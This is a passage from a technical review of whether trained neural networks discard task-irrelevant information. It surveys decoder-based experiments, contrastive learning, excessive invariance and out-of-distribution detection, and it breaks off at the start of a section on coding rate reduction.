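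This is a practical concern when the activations are available to more than the original classifier. Xu and colleagues examined methods that try to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, by training a representation until an adversary network can no longer predict the attribute from it. On three standard datasets, the methods worked against the kind of adversary used in training, but other kinds of network usually extracted more information about the attribute. So a claim that a representation has discarded a nuisance in this sense is incomplete unless it specifies the decoder.

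## What decoders find in trained networks, 2020 to 2026

Usable information is much easier to estimate than mutual information, so researchers can use it to test large networks for minimality. They choose a variable that the task does not require, train a decoder to read it from a layer, and track the result as the network trains. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of this kind on networks trained with ordinary SGD and cross-entropy.

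For a layer z and a variable v, they estimate

I_u(z;v) = H(v) − L

where L is the average cross-entropy of one small neural network that predicts v from z, measured on examples it did not train on. Since cross-entropy is at least H(v|z), I_u is a lower bound on I(z;v), apart from sampling error.

### The checkerboard task

The first test uses a task that neuroscientists designed for monkeys. The monkey sees a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green, and must reach for the target that matches the checkerboard's main colour. The network receives that colour and the positions of the targets, and must output the direction of the reach, left or right. The positions are random on every trial, so a red checkerboard calls for a left reach half the time. Colour is therefore independent of direction, which makes it a nuisance variable even though the network needs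 it to work out the answer.

With two colours, measuring a layer's information about colour is enough to test whether the layer is minimal. Apart from a little added noise, the input contains 2 bits, one for colour and one for arrangement, and the direction is 1 bit. Direction and colour together determine the arrangement, so if a layer determines the direction, any further information it has about colour or arrangement will appear as information about colour. A layer with 1 bit about direction and none about colour is minimal and sufficient, except for any noise it retains.

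The last layer of a small ReLU network, with layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units, came close to a minimal sufficient representation. After 100 epochs, the early layers still contained colour information, but the last layer contained about 1 bit of information on direction and approximately zero on colour. In plots of its three units, red and green trials overlapped, while left and right trials were separate.

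Kleinman and colleagues also tried versions with 10 and 20 colours and the same number of directions, using a larger network. Throughout training, its last layer had almost no usable information about colour, out of a possible 3.32 and 4.32 bits respectively. A layer can therefore lack information about a nuisance variable without ever going through a compression phase.

The amount of colour information left after training depended on the starting weights. When the researchers first trained a network to report colour for 20 epochs and then switched to direction, colour information fell but did not reach zero. In the two-colour network, red and green trials that called for one of the directions stayed in separate clusters. Longer pretraining on colour left more colour information and made the networks less accurate on new trials. Pretraining changes the weights in many ways, so the leftover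 information may not have caused the drop in accuracy. The experiment does show that SGD leaves irrelevant information in the network from some starting weights.

Kleinman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making*, repeated the test on a recurrent network with three areas in sequence and on recordings from monkeys:

| Where the decoder reads | Direction, bits | Colour, bits |
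|---|---|---|
| Network, first area | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Network, third area | 0.97 | 0.0078 |
| Monkey, prefrontal cortex | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Monkey, premotor cortex | 0.64 | 0.005 |

In the network, the connections between areas were aligned with the activity patterns that encode direction, so they passed on little other information. The monkey data are consistent with this but are weaker evidence, because the decoders used only small groups of neurons and found little colour information even in prefrontal cortex.

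### Odd and even classes of photographs

For a more realistic test, Kleinman and colleagues numbered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 to predict only whether a photograph's class was odd or even. The class label contains 3.32 bits. One bit specifies whether the class is odd or even, and the other 2.32 bits, which are independent of the task, specify which of the five classes in that group it is. A minimal layer would therefore contain exactly 1 bit about the class.

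In the network's last layer, usable information about the class first rose well above 1 bit. It dropped around epoch 100 and eventually fell to the amount that the odd-or-even answer itself provides. The layer had thus encoded differences between, say, two odd classes, which the training labels didn't mark, and then lost them. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed this sequence, and here it appeared in a modern ReLU network, measured without binning.

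The fall depended on the training settings:

| Initial learning rate | Batch size | Does class information fall after its rise? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64 or 128 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 256, 512 or 1,024 | No |
| 0.05 or 0.075 | 128 | Yes |
| 0.001 or 0.01 | 128 | No |

This agrees with the general idea that noisier training discards more information. In Chaudhari and Soatto's analysis, the strength of SGD's implicit penalty depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. A rate of 0.05 with batches of 128 gives the same ratio as a rate of 0.1 with batches of 256, yet class information fell only in the first case. Unless chance variation between runs explains the difference, the ratio alone does not determine whether class information falls.

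The learning rate shrank by 3 percent per epoch, so by epoch 100 it had dropped from 0.1 to about 0.005. Another network started at a higher rate than that, 0.01, and never lost the class information. Large steps early in training may therefore matter more than the amount of noise at the time the class information is lost.

Minimality made little difference to accuracy in some of these comparisons. The network with an initial rate of 0.01 kept its extra class information and still reached 95.8 percent accuracy, while the networks that started at 0.075 and 0.05 reached 96.5 and 96.8 percent. The network with a rate of 0.001 reached only 92 percent.

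Results also varied with the architecture and the data. In All-CNN, class information rose and then fell substantially, but did not reach the minimum. On CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 groups of related classes, a ResNet-18 trained to predict the groups came close to a minimal representation without a visible rise and fall. The authors suggest that the training settings may have been unsuitable, that classes within a group may be too similar for the network to pick up much extra information, or that 500 images per class may be too few.

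They then trained a network on the 100 classes for 20 epochs before switching to the 20 groups. Class information now rose and then fell, and accuracy on the groups increased from 83.5 to 85.6 percent. Kleinman and colleagues see this as support for the idea that gaining and then discarding information leads to better representations. A simpler explanation is that the pretrained network had been trained on more detailed labels than the other network. This could also explain why pretraining helped here but hurt in the checkerboard task, since the class determines the group but colour alone provides no information about direction.

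### The limits of decoder tests

A decoder that succeeds on new examples proves that the information is present, but a decoder can also fail when the information is there, because I_u is only a lower bound on the mutual information. In the scrambled-bits example, a linear classifier extracted no information from a representation that contained the entire input. Kleinman and colleagues used nonlinear decoders, which can extract more, but these were small. The one for CIFAR-10 had two hidden layers and was trained on 7,500 examples. Kleinman and colleagues leave open how close such estimates come to the true mutual information.

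The test also covers only the variable the researcher chooses. In the two-colour checkerboard task, colour accounts for all the irrelevant information except the noise. But a photograph also has a background, a viewpoint and lighting, and the last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 units in which to represent them. A representation that lacks information about one nuisance variable may still contain information about others, and so not be minimal.

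Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) show in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* how much the decoder can matter. They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with merged classes, but merged them in pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. Their main experiment used the same initial learning rate and weight decay as Kleinman and colleagues. By the end of training, the last-layer activations had gathered into five tight clusters, one per merged label. This clustering, called neural collapse, looks as if the activations have lost all information except the label.

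They then looked for the original classes inside each cluster:

1. They took the activations for one merged label at a time and mapped them onto a plane with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together.
2. They divided each map into two groups, without using the original labels.
3. They trained a linear classifier to predict these ten groups from the activations.

The classifier identified the original class of test images with 93 percent accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. If the clusters had contained no information about the original classes, the classifier could not have done much better than 50 percent. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

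The two studies do not directly contradict each other, since one merged classes in pairs and the other in fives, and their learning-rate schedules may have differed. But the decoders could plausibly explain the different results. Yang and colleagues examine each cluster separately, so they can detect differences that are tiny compared with the distance between clusters. A small decoder trained on all the activations at once may miss them. Neither group tested the other's decoder on its own networks.

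Yang and colleagues found these hidden groups in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older convolutional architecture. How clear the groups were varied with the learning rate and weight decay. The groups also depended on which classes shared a label. With CIFAR-100's official groups, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, though both were separate from buses and trains. The classes were much easier to tell apart when the groups were random. This fits Kleinman and colleagues' near-minimal result on the official groups, since a network has less to discard if it never separates similar classes.

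### Networks that estimate a quantity

The experiments so far involve classification, where a minimal representation has only a few distinct states. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) studied networks that estimate a continuous quantity from noisy signals. For these tasks they could calculate the exact posterior, the probability of each possible answer given the input. A minimal sufficient representation would contain the posterior and nothing else about the input.

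Earlier researchers had trained a network to combine two cues, frozen its hidden layer and connected that layer to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network performed optimally, which they took as evidence that the hidden layer encoded probabilities. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a hidden layer that only copies its inputs would pass the same test. Their own test, the functional information bottleneck, uses one decoder to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to reconstruct the input. If the layer is minimal and sufficient, the first decoder should succeed and the second should fail.

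They applied it to three tasks:

- In cue combination, two groups of 50 simulated neurons respond to the same stimulus, and the network estimates it. The overall strength of each group's response varies from trial to trial and is a nuisance.
- In coordinate transformation, each group responds to a different stimulus, and the network estimates their sum.
- In Kalman filtering, the network follows a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements. The best estimate weighs each new measurement against the previous estimate according to how reliable each is.

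For comparison, they built one network that copies its inputs and another whose hidden layer encodes only the posterior. In the first two tasks, the trained networks had one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units. The posterior was fairly easy to decode from this layer, but the inputs could be reconstructed about as easily as from the copying network, so the trained networks had rearranged the input without discarding much of it.

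The Kalman filtering networks were recurrent and had only 13 hidden units. They lost some information, especially about older measurements, but less than the optimal filter does. As training continued, the posterior became harder to decode and the inputs became easier to reconstruct. Both changes moved the networks away from a minimal sufficient representation. Even networks with 5 hidden units performed well, although they encoded the posterior no better than a limited copying network did.

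Two features of the design made minimal representations less likely. The squared-error loss rewards only the best single estimate, so training did not directly encourage the networks to represent the whole posterior. In the first two tasks, the only hidden layer also received the raw input and had twice as many units as there were inputs. Early layers in the checkerboard networks retained irrelevant information too. These factors don't explain the results from the small recurrent networks, whose few units had to summarize a long series of measurements.

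Kalburge and Lengyel also distinguish between destroying irrelevant information and the weaker standard of storing it where it does not affect a linear readout. To test for the latter, they compared linear and nonlinear decoders of the posterior. In cue combination a linear decoder did well, but it would also have done well on a copy of the input. In coordinate transformation the gap between decoders was about the same before and after training, and in Kalman filtering there was little sign of a linear code. So these networks do not consistently meet the weaker standard either.

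### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models predict their output from human-named concepts, with one component of z for each concept. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual loss trains each component to encode its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information.

They measured how much z reduces the uncertainty about a nuisance n once the concepts c are known:

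[H(n|c) − H(n|c,z)] / H(n)

The estimates come from two decoders, one that uses only the concepts and one that uses both the concepts and z. The clearest cases are nuisances unrelated to the task. In MPI3D, a set of robot arm images, the nuisance was the arm's position on its vertical axis. In Shapes3D, which shows simple objects in a room, it was the orientation.

| Model | MPI3D, percent | Shapes3D, percent |
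|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.3 | 42.7 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 7.4 | 20.6 |
| Concept bottleneck model with an added penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The penalty is a variational upper bound on I(z_j;x|c_j), the information that component z_j contains about the input x beyond what its concept c_j provides. In practice, it is the squared distance between the component and a fixed value for the concept. Fischer proposed the same kind of penalty, with the task in place of the concept.

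At its weakest setting, the penalty removed all detectable information about orientation in Shapes3D, and the model still classified every test image correctly. After ordinary training, therefore, the layer contained information that was unnecessary for the task. In MPI3D, the weakest setting lowered accuracy from 99.9 to 92.7 percent. The penalized models also add Gaussian noise to z, whereas the standard ones are deterministic, so the penalty may not be the only cause of these differences.

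Stronger penalties lowered accuracy because they also removed information that the task needs but the concepts do not supply. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell to 24.9 percent on MPI3D and 30.1 percent on Shapes3D. The penalty removed much less from the more varied photographs in CIFAR-10, where leakage of attributes outside the chosen concepts dropped only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent, while accuracy fell from 73.8 to 70.5 percent. Those attributes correlate with the class, so they are not nuisances in the strict sense, and keeping them can help a network classify images.

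### Yes-or-no questions about images

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) traced irrelevant information through to a model's output. They showed an image to three vision-language models, which accept both images and text, and asked whether the image contained a certain object. The models had to reply in one word, so the answer holds at most 1 bit.

A language model produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The researchers trained linear decoders on the model's hidden state, on the two scores for "yes" and "no", and on larger sets of top scores. Some of the images were computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B:

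| What the decoder reads | Size of the object in question, percent correct | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 89 | 0.60 |
| Two scores, "yes" and "no" | 56 | 1.78 |
| About 70 top scores | 81 | 1.27 |
| Over 500 top scores | 87 | 0.84 |

The questions rarely mentioned size and were never about the other objects. The result was similar for photographs. When the question was about something else, a decoder using the hidden state could tell with 94 percent accuracy whether a person was present. Accuracy was 73 percent when the decoder used about 70 top scores instead, and no better than chance when it used two.

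The "yes" and "no" scores are thus close to minimal with respect to these variables, but the rest of the output is not. The two scores should also retain whatever legitimately affects the answer, such as how blurred the image is. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that the scores predict the level of image noise with high accuracy, but their figures for the generated scenes are weaker, with an error of about 0.78 compared with 1.00 for the baseline.

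Outsiders can access the extra information because several commercial services reveal the 20 highest scores. When the researchers gave the decoder only these scores, it still identified the object's size 66 to 67 percent of the time. In the two tasks where they varied the amount of data, 100 queries were enough to train a decoder that did better than chance.

These models are far from minimal for the question in the prompt, but they were not trained on that question alone. According to the paper, a general-purpose model has to support many tasks nobody specifies in advance, so the target of the bottleneck is unclear. The paper also mentions residual connections (skip connections), which make it easy for information to pass through the network unchanged.

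### Comparing trained layers with random ones

A decoder may recover less from a late layer than from an early one for reasons other than training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to recognize one of the three, and also tested untrained networks. Linear decoders could read all three features from the upper layers of the untrained networks, but in AlexNet the decoders' accuracy fell from layer to layer even before training.

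Training made the relevant feature easier to decode, unless a decoder could already read it perfectly. It suppressed the irrelevant features without removing them, since they became harder to decode than in an untrained network but stayed above chance.

When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured the one that was easier to decode before training, and the other sometimes became less decodable than in an untrained network. The features a layer retains thus depend partly on how easy the architecture makes them to extract, as well as on their relevance to the label.

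Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They measured how well a linear decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Each filter takes a small patch of the previous layer's activations as input, so the decoder predicts one patch from the outputs at that position. The score is R², the share of the patch's variance that the reconstruction explains.

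In seven of the networks, the first layer whose filters cover more than one position scored about 1.0, while the last such layer scored only 0.1 to 0.4. The last such layer scored 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0, up from 0.49 in the layer before it in EfficientNet-B0.

The networks may keep most of the image despite these low scores. In one group of ResNet-50 layers, each patch has 1,152 numbers and the output at that position has 128, so a linear decoder usually cannot recover the whole patch from that output alone. But neighbouring patches overlap, so the outputs at other positions may contain what is missing. If such a layer produces an output at every position, it has as many outputs as inputs overall. The best predictor of the score was the number of independent directions in which the patches vary, relative to the number of output channels.

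To isolate the effect of training, the researchers replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and kept its input the same. They added two architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for 13 networks in total. In 10 of the 13, the trained weights preserved less of the patch on average than random weights did. The differences ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and several were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which the researchers consider too small to rely on.

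The averages may be so small because two effects oppose each other. Giving a random layer the trained layer's pattern of inactive units lowered the score in all 13 networks. Giving it the directions that the trained weights respond to raised the score in 11 of them. Training seems to align a layer's filters with the parts of its input that vary most, while the layer's activation pattern discards more of that input. Spiridonov and colleagues found no overall trend that held for every architecture.

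A high score can also mean that earlier layers have already discarded a lot. In the last layer of ResNet-18, the score was 0.93 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 after training on CIFAR-100. The average difference between the two datasets was almost the same when the tested layers had random weights, so the difference comes from the inputs to those layers. The CIFAR-10 network has only ten classes to separate, so these inputs may vary in fewer directions and be easier to reconstruct. The measure therefore cannot rank whole networks by how close they are to minimal.

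### Why the results disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Task | Layer | Irrelevant information after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinman and colleagues | Direction of a reach | Last hidden layer | Almost none, unless the network first learned colour |
| Kleinman and colleagues | Odd or even class | Last hidden layer | Almost none in ResNet-18 with small batches and large learning rates |
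| Yang and colleagues | Classes merged in pairs | Last hidden layer | Enough to identify the original class in 93 percent of images |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Shape, texture or colour | Upper layers | Less than before training, but above chance |
| Kalburge and Lengyel | Estimating a quantity | Only hidden layer | Most of the input in two tasks, less in the third |
| Almudévar and colleagues | Concepts and object shape | Concept layer | Some, and none detectable with a penalty |
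| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Yes-or-no question | Hidden state | Much of the image content tested |

Layer depth explains part of the disagreement. The checkerboard networks had minimal representations only near the output, while Kalburge and Lengyel tested layers that receive the input directly. But depth cannot explain all of it, because Yang and colleagues also used the last hidden layer.

Another likely factor is the penalty for keeping irrelevant information. Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025) tested this in a controlled way in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*. They trained recurrent networks of 50 units to predict a reward from the colour and shape of a stimulus. The width of the shape never mattered. They varied the noise in the units and the strength of a penalty on overall activity, and trained ten networks in each of three main conditions.

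With little noise and a weak penalty on activity, a linear decoder could easily read the width. When either was high, or both were moderate, the width was hard to decode. The networks did the task about equally well in all these cases, so they discarded the width because of the noise or the penalty, not just because they performed well. This is close to the original argument for Information Dropout, that noise and a penalty discourage networks from keeping irrelevant information.

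The same factor could explain the effects of batch size and learning rate in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and the success of the penalty in concept bottleneck models. Small batches alone are not enough. Hermann and Lampinen still found irrelevant features with batches of 64, although they used a low learning rate and Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

The task probably matters too. A classifier can reduce its loss by moving all images with the same label closer together, which also makes the differences between them harder to detect. A network that estimates a continuous quantity has to distinguish many different answers. For a general-purpose model, information that is irrelevant to one question may be needed to answer another.

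None of these studies varied architecture, task, layer and training independently while using the same decoder. The 93 percent result came from clusters that appeared to have collapsed, so the choice of decoder is especially important. Reports of nearly zero irrelevant information are therefore less reliable than reports that some remains.

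## When the later task is not known in advance, 2019 to 2026

In the three-bit example, where x = (y, n1, n2), the minimal sufficient representation z for y is y itself. A later attempt to predict n1 from z can only be a guess, although x contains n1. By the data processing inequality, no further processing of z can restore n1.

Achille and Soatto's theory takes the task as given. In the 2018 version of their invariance paper, they state that they do not address transfer learning, which reuses a representation trained for one task on another. But in much of deep learning, developers now train a large network once, often without labels, and later apply it to tasks they did not have in mind during training. Something other than a label must then determine what information the network keeps.

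### Two views in place of a label

In contrastive learning, pairs of related inputs do this job. The usual procedure for images is:

1. Make two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it. These copies are called views, v1 and v2.
2. Encode the views as z1 and z2.
3. Train the encoders so that z1 identifies its partner z2 among codes from other photographs.

The standard loss, InfoNCE, is the cross-entropy of this matching task. With K candidates, log K minus the loss is a lower bound on I(v1;v2), so an estimate with 1,024 candidates cannot exceed 10 bits.

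Each view acts as the label for the other, so z1 is sufficient if I(z1;v2) = I(v1;v2). Suppose the views in the three-bit example are v1 = (y, n1) and v2 = (y, n2). They share only y, so the minimal sufficient z1 is y. If the views were (y, n1) and (n1, n2) instead, the minimal sufficient z1 would be n1.

A minimal sufficient code can contain more information than the views share, though researchers often simplify by saying it contains only the shared information. For example, if each view is ten flips of the same coin, the minimal z1 is the number of heads, which contains 3.46 bits, while the views share at most 1.23 bits.

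### The case for sharing as little as possible

In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) argue for minimality, provided that the later task y is known. The best views then share as little information as possible while each still contains everything the input reveals about y. If they share less than I(x;y), the representation lacks information about the task, and if they share more, it contains irrelevant information that can worsen generalization.

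To test this, they cut two patches from the same photograph and varied the distance between them, since patches further apart have less in common. As the distance grew from 64 to 384 pixels, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the resulting features rose, peaked at 128 pixels, and then fell. When they varied how heavily they cropped or recoloured images, accuracy also peaked at an intermediate strength.

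They also trained a network to transform the colours of an image before splitting them into two views. When the network was trained only to reduce the information the views shared, results varied widely between runs. The transformation raised average accuracy from 81.5 to 82.4 percent for images in red, green and blue channels, but lowered it from 86.6 to 84.3 percent for a colour format that already separates brightness from colour. Adding 5,000 labelled images, so that each view had to remain informative about the class, raised the two results to 86.0 and 87.0 percent. Removing shared information therefore improved accuracy reliably only when labels indicated what to keep.

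Another experiment shows how strongly the best views depend on the task. Tian and colleagues made videos of a digit moving over a background photograph, and controlled which properties the two views had in common. They then trained linear decoders on the frozen representation:

| What the views share | Digit errors, percent | Background errors, percent | Position error, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
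| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |

Guessing among ten classes gives a 90 percent error rate. As expected, decoders did best on a property when the views shared only that property, or nearly so. More surprisingly, the decoders in the last row could read only the background, even though the views shared all three properties and a sufficient code would contain all three. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background offers a shortcut. A digit narrows the candidates only to about a tenth, while a particular background photograph can be almost enough to identify the match. Contrastive training can therefore lose information that the views share as well as information that they do not.

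### The case against

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, consider a later task T that depends partly on information the views do not share. Their main theorem gives the loss exactly:

I(v1;T) = I(z_min;T) + I(v1;T|v2)

Here z_min is the minimal sufficient code for v1. The last term is the information about the task T that is in v1 but not in v2, and z_min contains none of it. If v1 = (y, n1), v2 = (y, n2) and T = n1, the three terms are 1, 0 and 1 bit, in that order.

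The equation holds if v2 provides no information about T beyond what v1 provides, and if z_min contains only shared information. It fails, for instance, if v1 and v2 are independent fair bits and T is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither view alone provides any information about T, so the left side is 0, but the last term is 1 bit.

The weaker claim, that any other sufficient code is at least as good as z_min for every task on v1, holds for all discrete variables, because z_min is then a function of every other sufficient code. Wang and colleagues translate the lost information into prediction error. If the errors in estimating a continuous quantity follow a Gaussian, uniform or Laplace distribution, each missing bit quadruples the lowest achievable squared error.

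Their remedy reverses the sign of the bottleneck's penalty:

maximize I(z1;z2) + λ I(z1;v1) + λ I(z2;v2)

They cannot target information about T, because T is unknown during training, so they retain more information about the input in general. One version trains a decoder to reconstruct each view from its code. Another adds noise to the codes and pushes them apart, so that they remain distinguishable. The researchers applied both to SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, trained on CIFAR-10. They then measured the accuracy of linear classifiers on several datasets:

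| Training | CIFAR-10 | Textures | Flowers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.8 | 29.5 | 42.8 | 92.4 |
| With reconstruction | 85.8 | 33.7 | 54.2 | 95.8 |
| With codes pushed apart | 85.5 | 34.5 | 54.1 | 95.0 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the training dataset but rose by up to 11 percentage points on other datasets. The gains were smaller after training on ImageNet, which is more varied, with reconstruction raising accuracy from 93.5 to 94.5 percent on flowers and from 59.9 to 63.6 percent on CIFAR-100. When SimCLR was trained for longer without the extra term, its accuracy on other datasets declined. Setting the term's weight, λ, too high also reduced accuracy, so retaining more information did not always help.

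The same remedy worked for ordinary classifiers. After supervised training on CIFAR-10, pushing the codes apart raised accuracy on flowers from 46.1 to 53.2 percent, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 93 percent. This supports the objection more directly because the original task was predicting a label, as in Achille and Soatto's theory.

The explanation is less well supported than the improvement. Wang and colleagues assume that contrastive codes are already close to minimal. As evidence, they report that two penalties meant to remove unshared information changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset. But a small change in accuracy is weak evidence of what the codes contain, and direct measurements in another setting showed plenty of unshared information.

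### Images and captions

A photograph and its caption are also two views, and each contains information the other lacks. The photograph, for example, shows each blade of grass. In *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this unshared information remains after contrastive training. They used computer-generated images, with a list of each image's properties in place of a caption, and left one property off the list. If training removed all unshared information, the image code would contain no information about the missing property.

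Measured with a linear decoder, however, the code for robot arm images removed 68.8 percent of the uncertainty about the missing colour of an object, and 12.4 percent for location. Deeper encoders generally retained less of this information. The result is expected because InfoNCE rewards codes for containing shared information but does not penalize them for containing other information. Contrastive training therefore cannot be relied on to produce minimal codes.

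Almudévar and colleagues argue that the extra information is harmful when a system has to translate between images and text, because it makes the codes for a matching image and caption differ. They add a penalty on the squared distance between those codes. They present the penalty as an upper bound on I(z;x), but this cannot be right, because if both encoders output exactly the shared content, the distance is zero although z still contains information about x. With Gaussian noise in the codes, the penalty instead limits what the image code contains about the image beyond what the caption provides, which is the extra information they argue is harmful.

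They tested the penalty on a system that writes captions by passing image codes to a language model. CIDEr measures how well the captions agree with ones that people wrote. The other columns show how often the system picks the correct match:

| Weight of the penalty | CIDEr | Caption for an image, percent | Image for a caption, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 64.2 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 92.3 | 64.0 | 52.3 |
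| 0.1 | 93.0 | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| 0.3 | 90.5 | 59.6 | 47.1 |

A moderate penalty improved the captions slightly but made matching less accurate. Matching depends only on information that images and captions share, so the penalty evidently removed some shared information too. In the experiments with generated images, training counteracted the penalty when it could adjust InfoNCE's temperature, which controls how sharply the loss separates matching from non-matching pairs. The temperature fell as the penalty rose, and the codes retained more unshared information than at a fixed temperature.

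These results support minimal representations when the purpose is known. The system had to describe images in words, so details that captions never mention were irrelevant. A user who later wanted to count blades of grass would need a different code.

### Images that change while the answer does not

A representation can also discard too much for its original task. i-RevNet had shown that hidden layers need not lose any information. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) later made the whole network invertible, including its output, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. The first 1,000 outputs are the scores for the ImageNet classes, and the rest are not used for classification.

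To see what the scores ignore, the researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5 percent, about the same as a ResNet-18's, so the result did not come from an unusually poor classifier. A search by gradient descent produced nearly the same effect in an ordinary ResNet-152.

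Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem to cross-entropy. Write z_s for the scores and z_n for the unused numbers. Since the network loses nothing,

I(x;y) = I(z_s;y) + I(z_n;y|z_s)

Cross-entropy training increases the first term. Once z_s determines the label on the training distribution, the second term is zero, and training does not push the network to use further evidence. The unused numbers may still contain much information about the label, as long as it duplicates information in the scores. In the MNIST network, a classifier that read only the unused numbers identified digits better than the scores did.

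The duplication matters when the inputs change. The researchers added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, whose location revealed the digit, and removed it from the test images. In another version, the background texture revealed the digit during training but was random in the test:

| Network and loss | Test errors without the pixel, percent | Test errors with random textures, percent |
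|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network, with the added penalty | 34.7 | 60.0 |

The penalty comes from a second classifier that tries to predict the label from z_n, while the main network learns to make that classifier fail. This pushes evidence about the label into the scores. The paper proves that the method preserves all the label information under certain changes in the inputs, but the proof assumes that none of this information is available only by combining z_s and z_n. For example, suppose that z_s records the digit indicated by the texture, and z_n records the difference between that digit and the real one. During training the difference is always zero, so z_n contains no information about the label and the penalty has no effect. When textures are random, the digit can be recovered from the sum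 of z_s and z_n but not from either one alone.

Training a classifier to keep its answer under any sufficiently small change to an image is a common defence against adversarial attacks, but it can make excessive invariance worse. Some small changes alter what the image shows, and Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained this way were more likely than undefended ones to miss them.

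### Failing to notice unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained only on slides of colon tissue does not need to recognize that an image is a tissue slide, because all its training images are. It may confidently diagnose a photograph of a house. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that minimality causes this failure. They divide the input into class features, which determine the label during training, and independent domain features, which distinguish one kind of image from another. They prove that a minimal sufficient representation contains no information about the domain features.

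The proof is sound for this idealized case, but it is close to a special case of the invariance theorem, with the domain features as the nuisance. The paper's claim that supervised training inevitably loses domain information does not follow, because cross-entropy does not penalize I(z;x).

The experiments used 11 datasets, each with one kind of image. The researchers withheld a third of the classes, trained networks on the rest, and tested whether detectors could recognize unfamiliar images. Some came from other domains, such as handwritten digits, and others from the withheld classes. The score is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95 percent. Zero is perfect, and guessing gives 95. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on two of the datasets:

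| What the detector uses | Colon, other domains | Colon, withheld classes | Kidney, other domains | Kidney, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's highest probability | 53.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 84.2 |
| Distances between the classifier's features | 12.5 | 40.8 | 3.8 | 91.4 |
| Features of a general pretrained network | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| Pretrained features first, then the classifier's | 0.2 | 41.5 | 0.4 | 92.2 |

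(The abstract gives 53 percent as the result for MNIST digits. It is the average over eight outside datasets, and the figure for MNIST is 38.2 percent.)

The practical advice is convincing. A network pretrained on varied images easily detects when an image comes from another domain, and the specialized classifier can handle the remaining images. On the colon dataset, this combination came close to the best result on both tests.

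The results do not show that the domain information is gone. For kidney tissue, the classifier's probabilities detected unfamiliar domains poorly, but using distances between the same network's features instead reduced the score from 76.6 to 3.8, so the features must contain a good deal of domain information. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure I(z;x_d), where x_d stands for the domain features, and that a detector may fail to use information that is present. As in the yes-or-no experiments with vision-language models, the output seems much closer to minimal than the layers before it.

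### An ideal that keeps variety

Some researchers reject the minimal sufficient target. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020) argued that learning the smallest set of features that predicts one label sacrifices generalization, robustness or transfer, and proposed maximal coding rate reduction instead. Buchanan and colleagues give the current form of this objective in their 2026 textbook. They want images of different classes to have clearly separate features, and the features within each class to be as varied as possible. For example, an apple differs from an orange in colour, shape and leaves, and a good representation should include all three, even if colour alone can tell the fruits apart.

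The objective measures variety by the number of bits needed to record the features with a given precision ε. Let Z be a table with d features for each of N images. If the features form a roughly Gaussian cloud, the number of bits per image is about

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + d/(Nε²) ZZᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, not mutual information. The determinant grows with the volume of the cloud. Training maximizes the difference between the rate for all images together and the average rate within classes:

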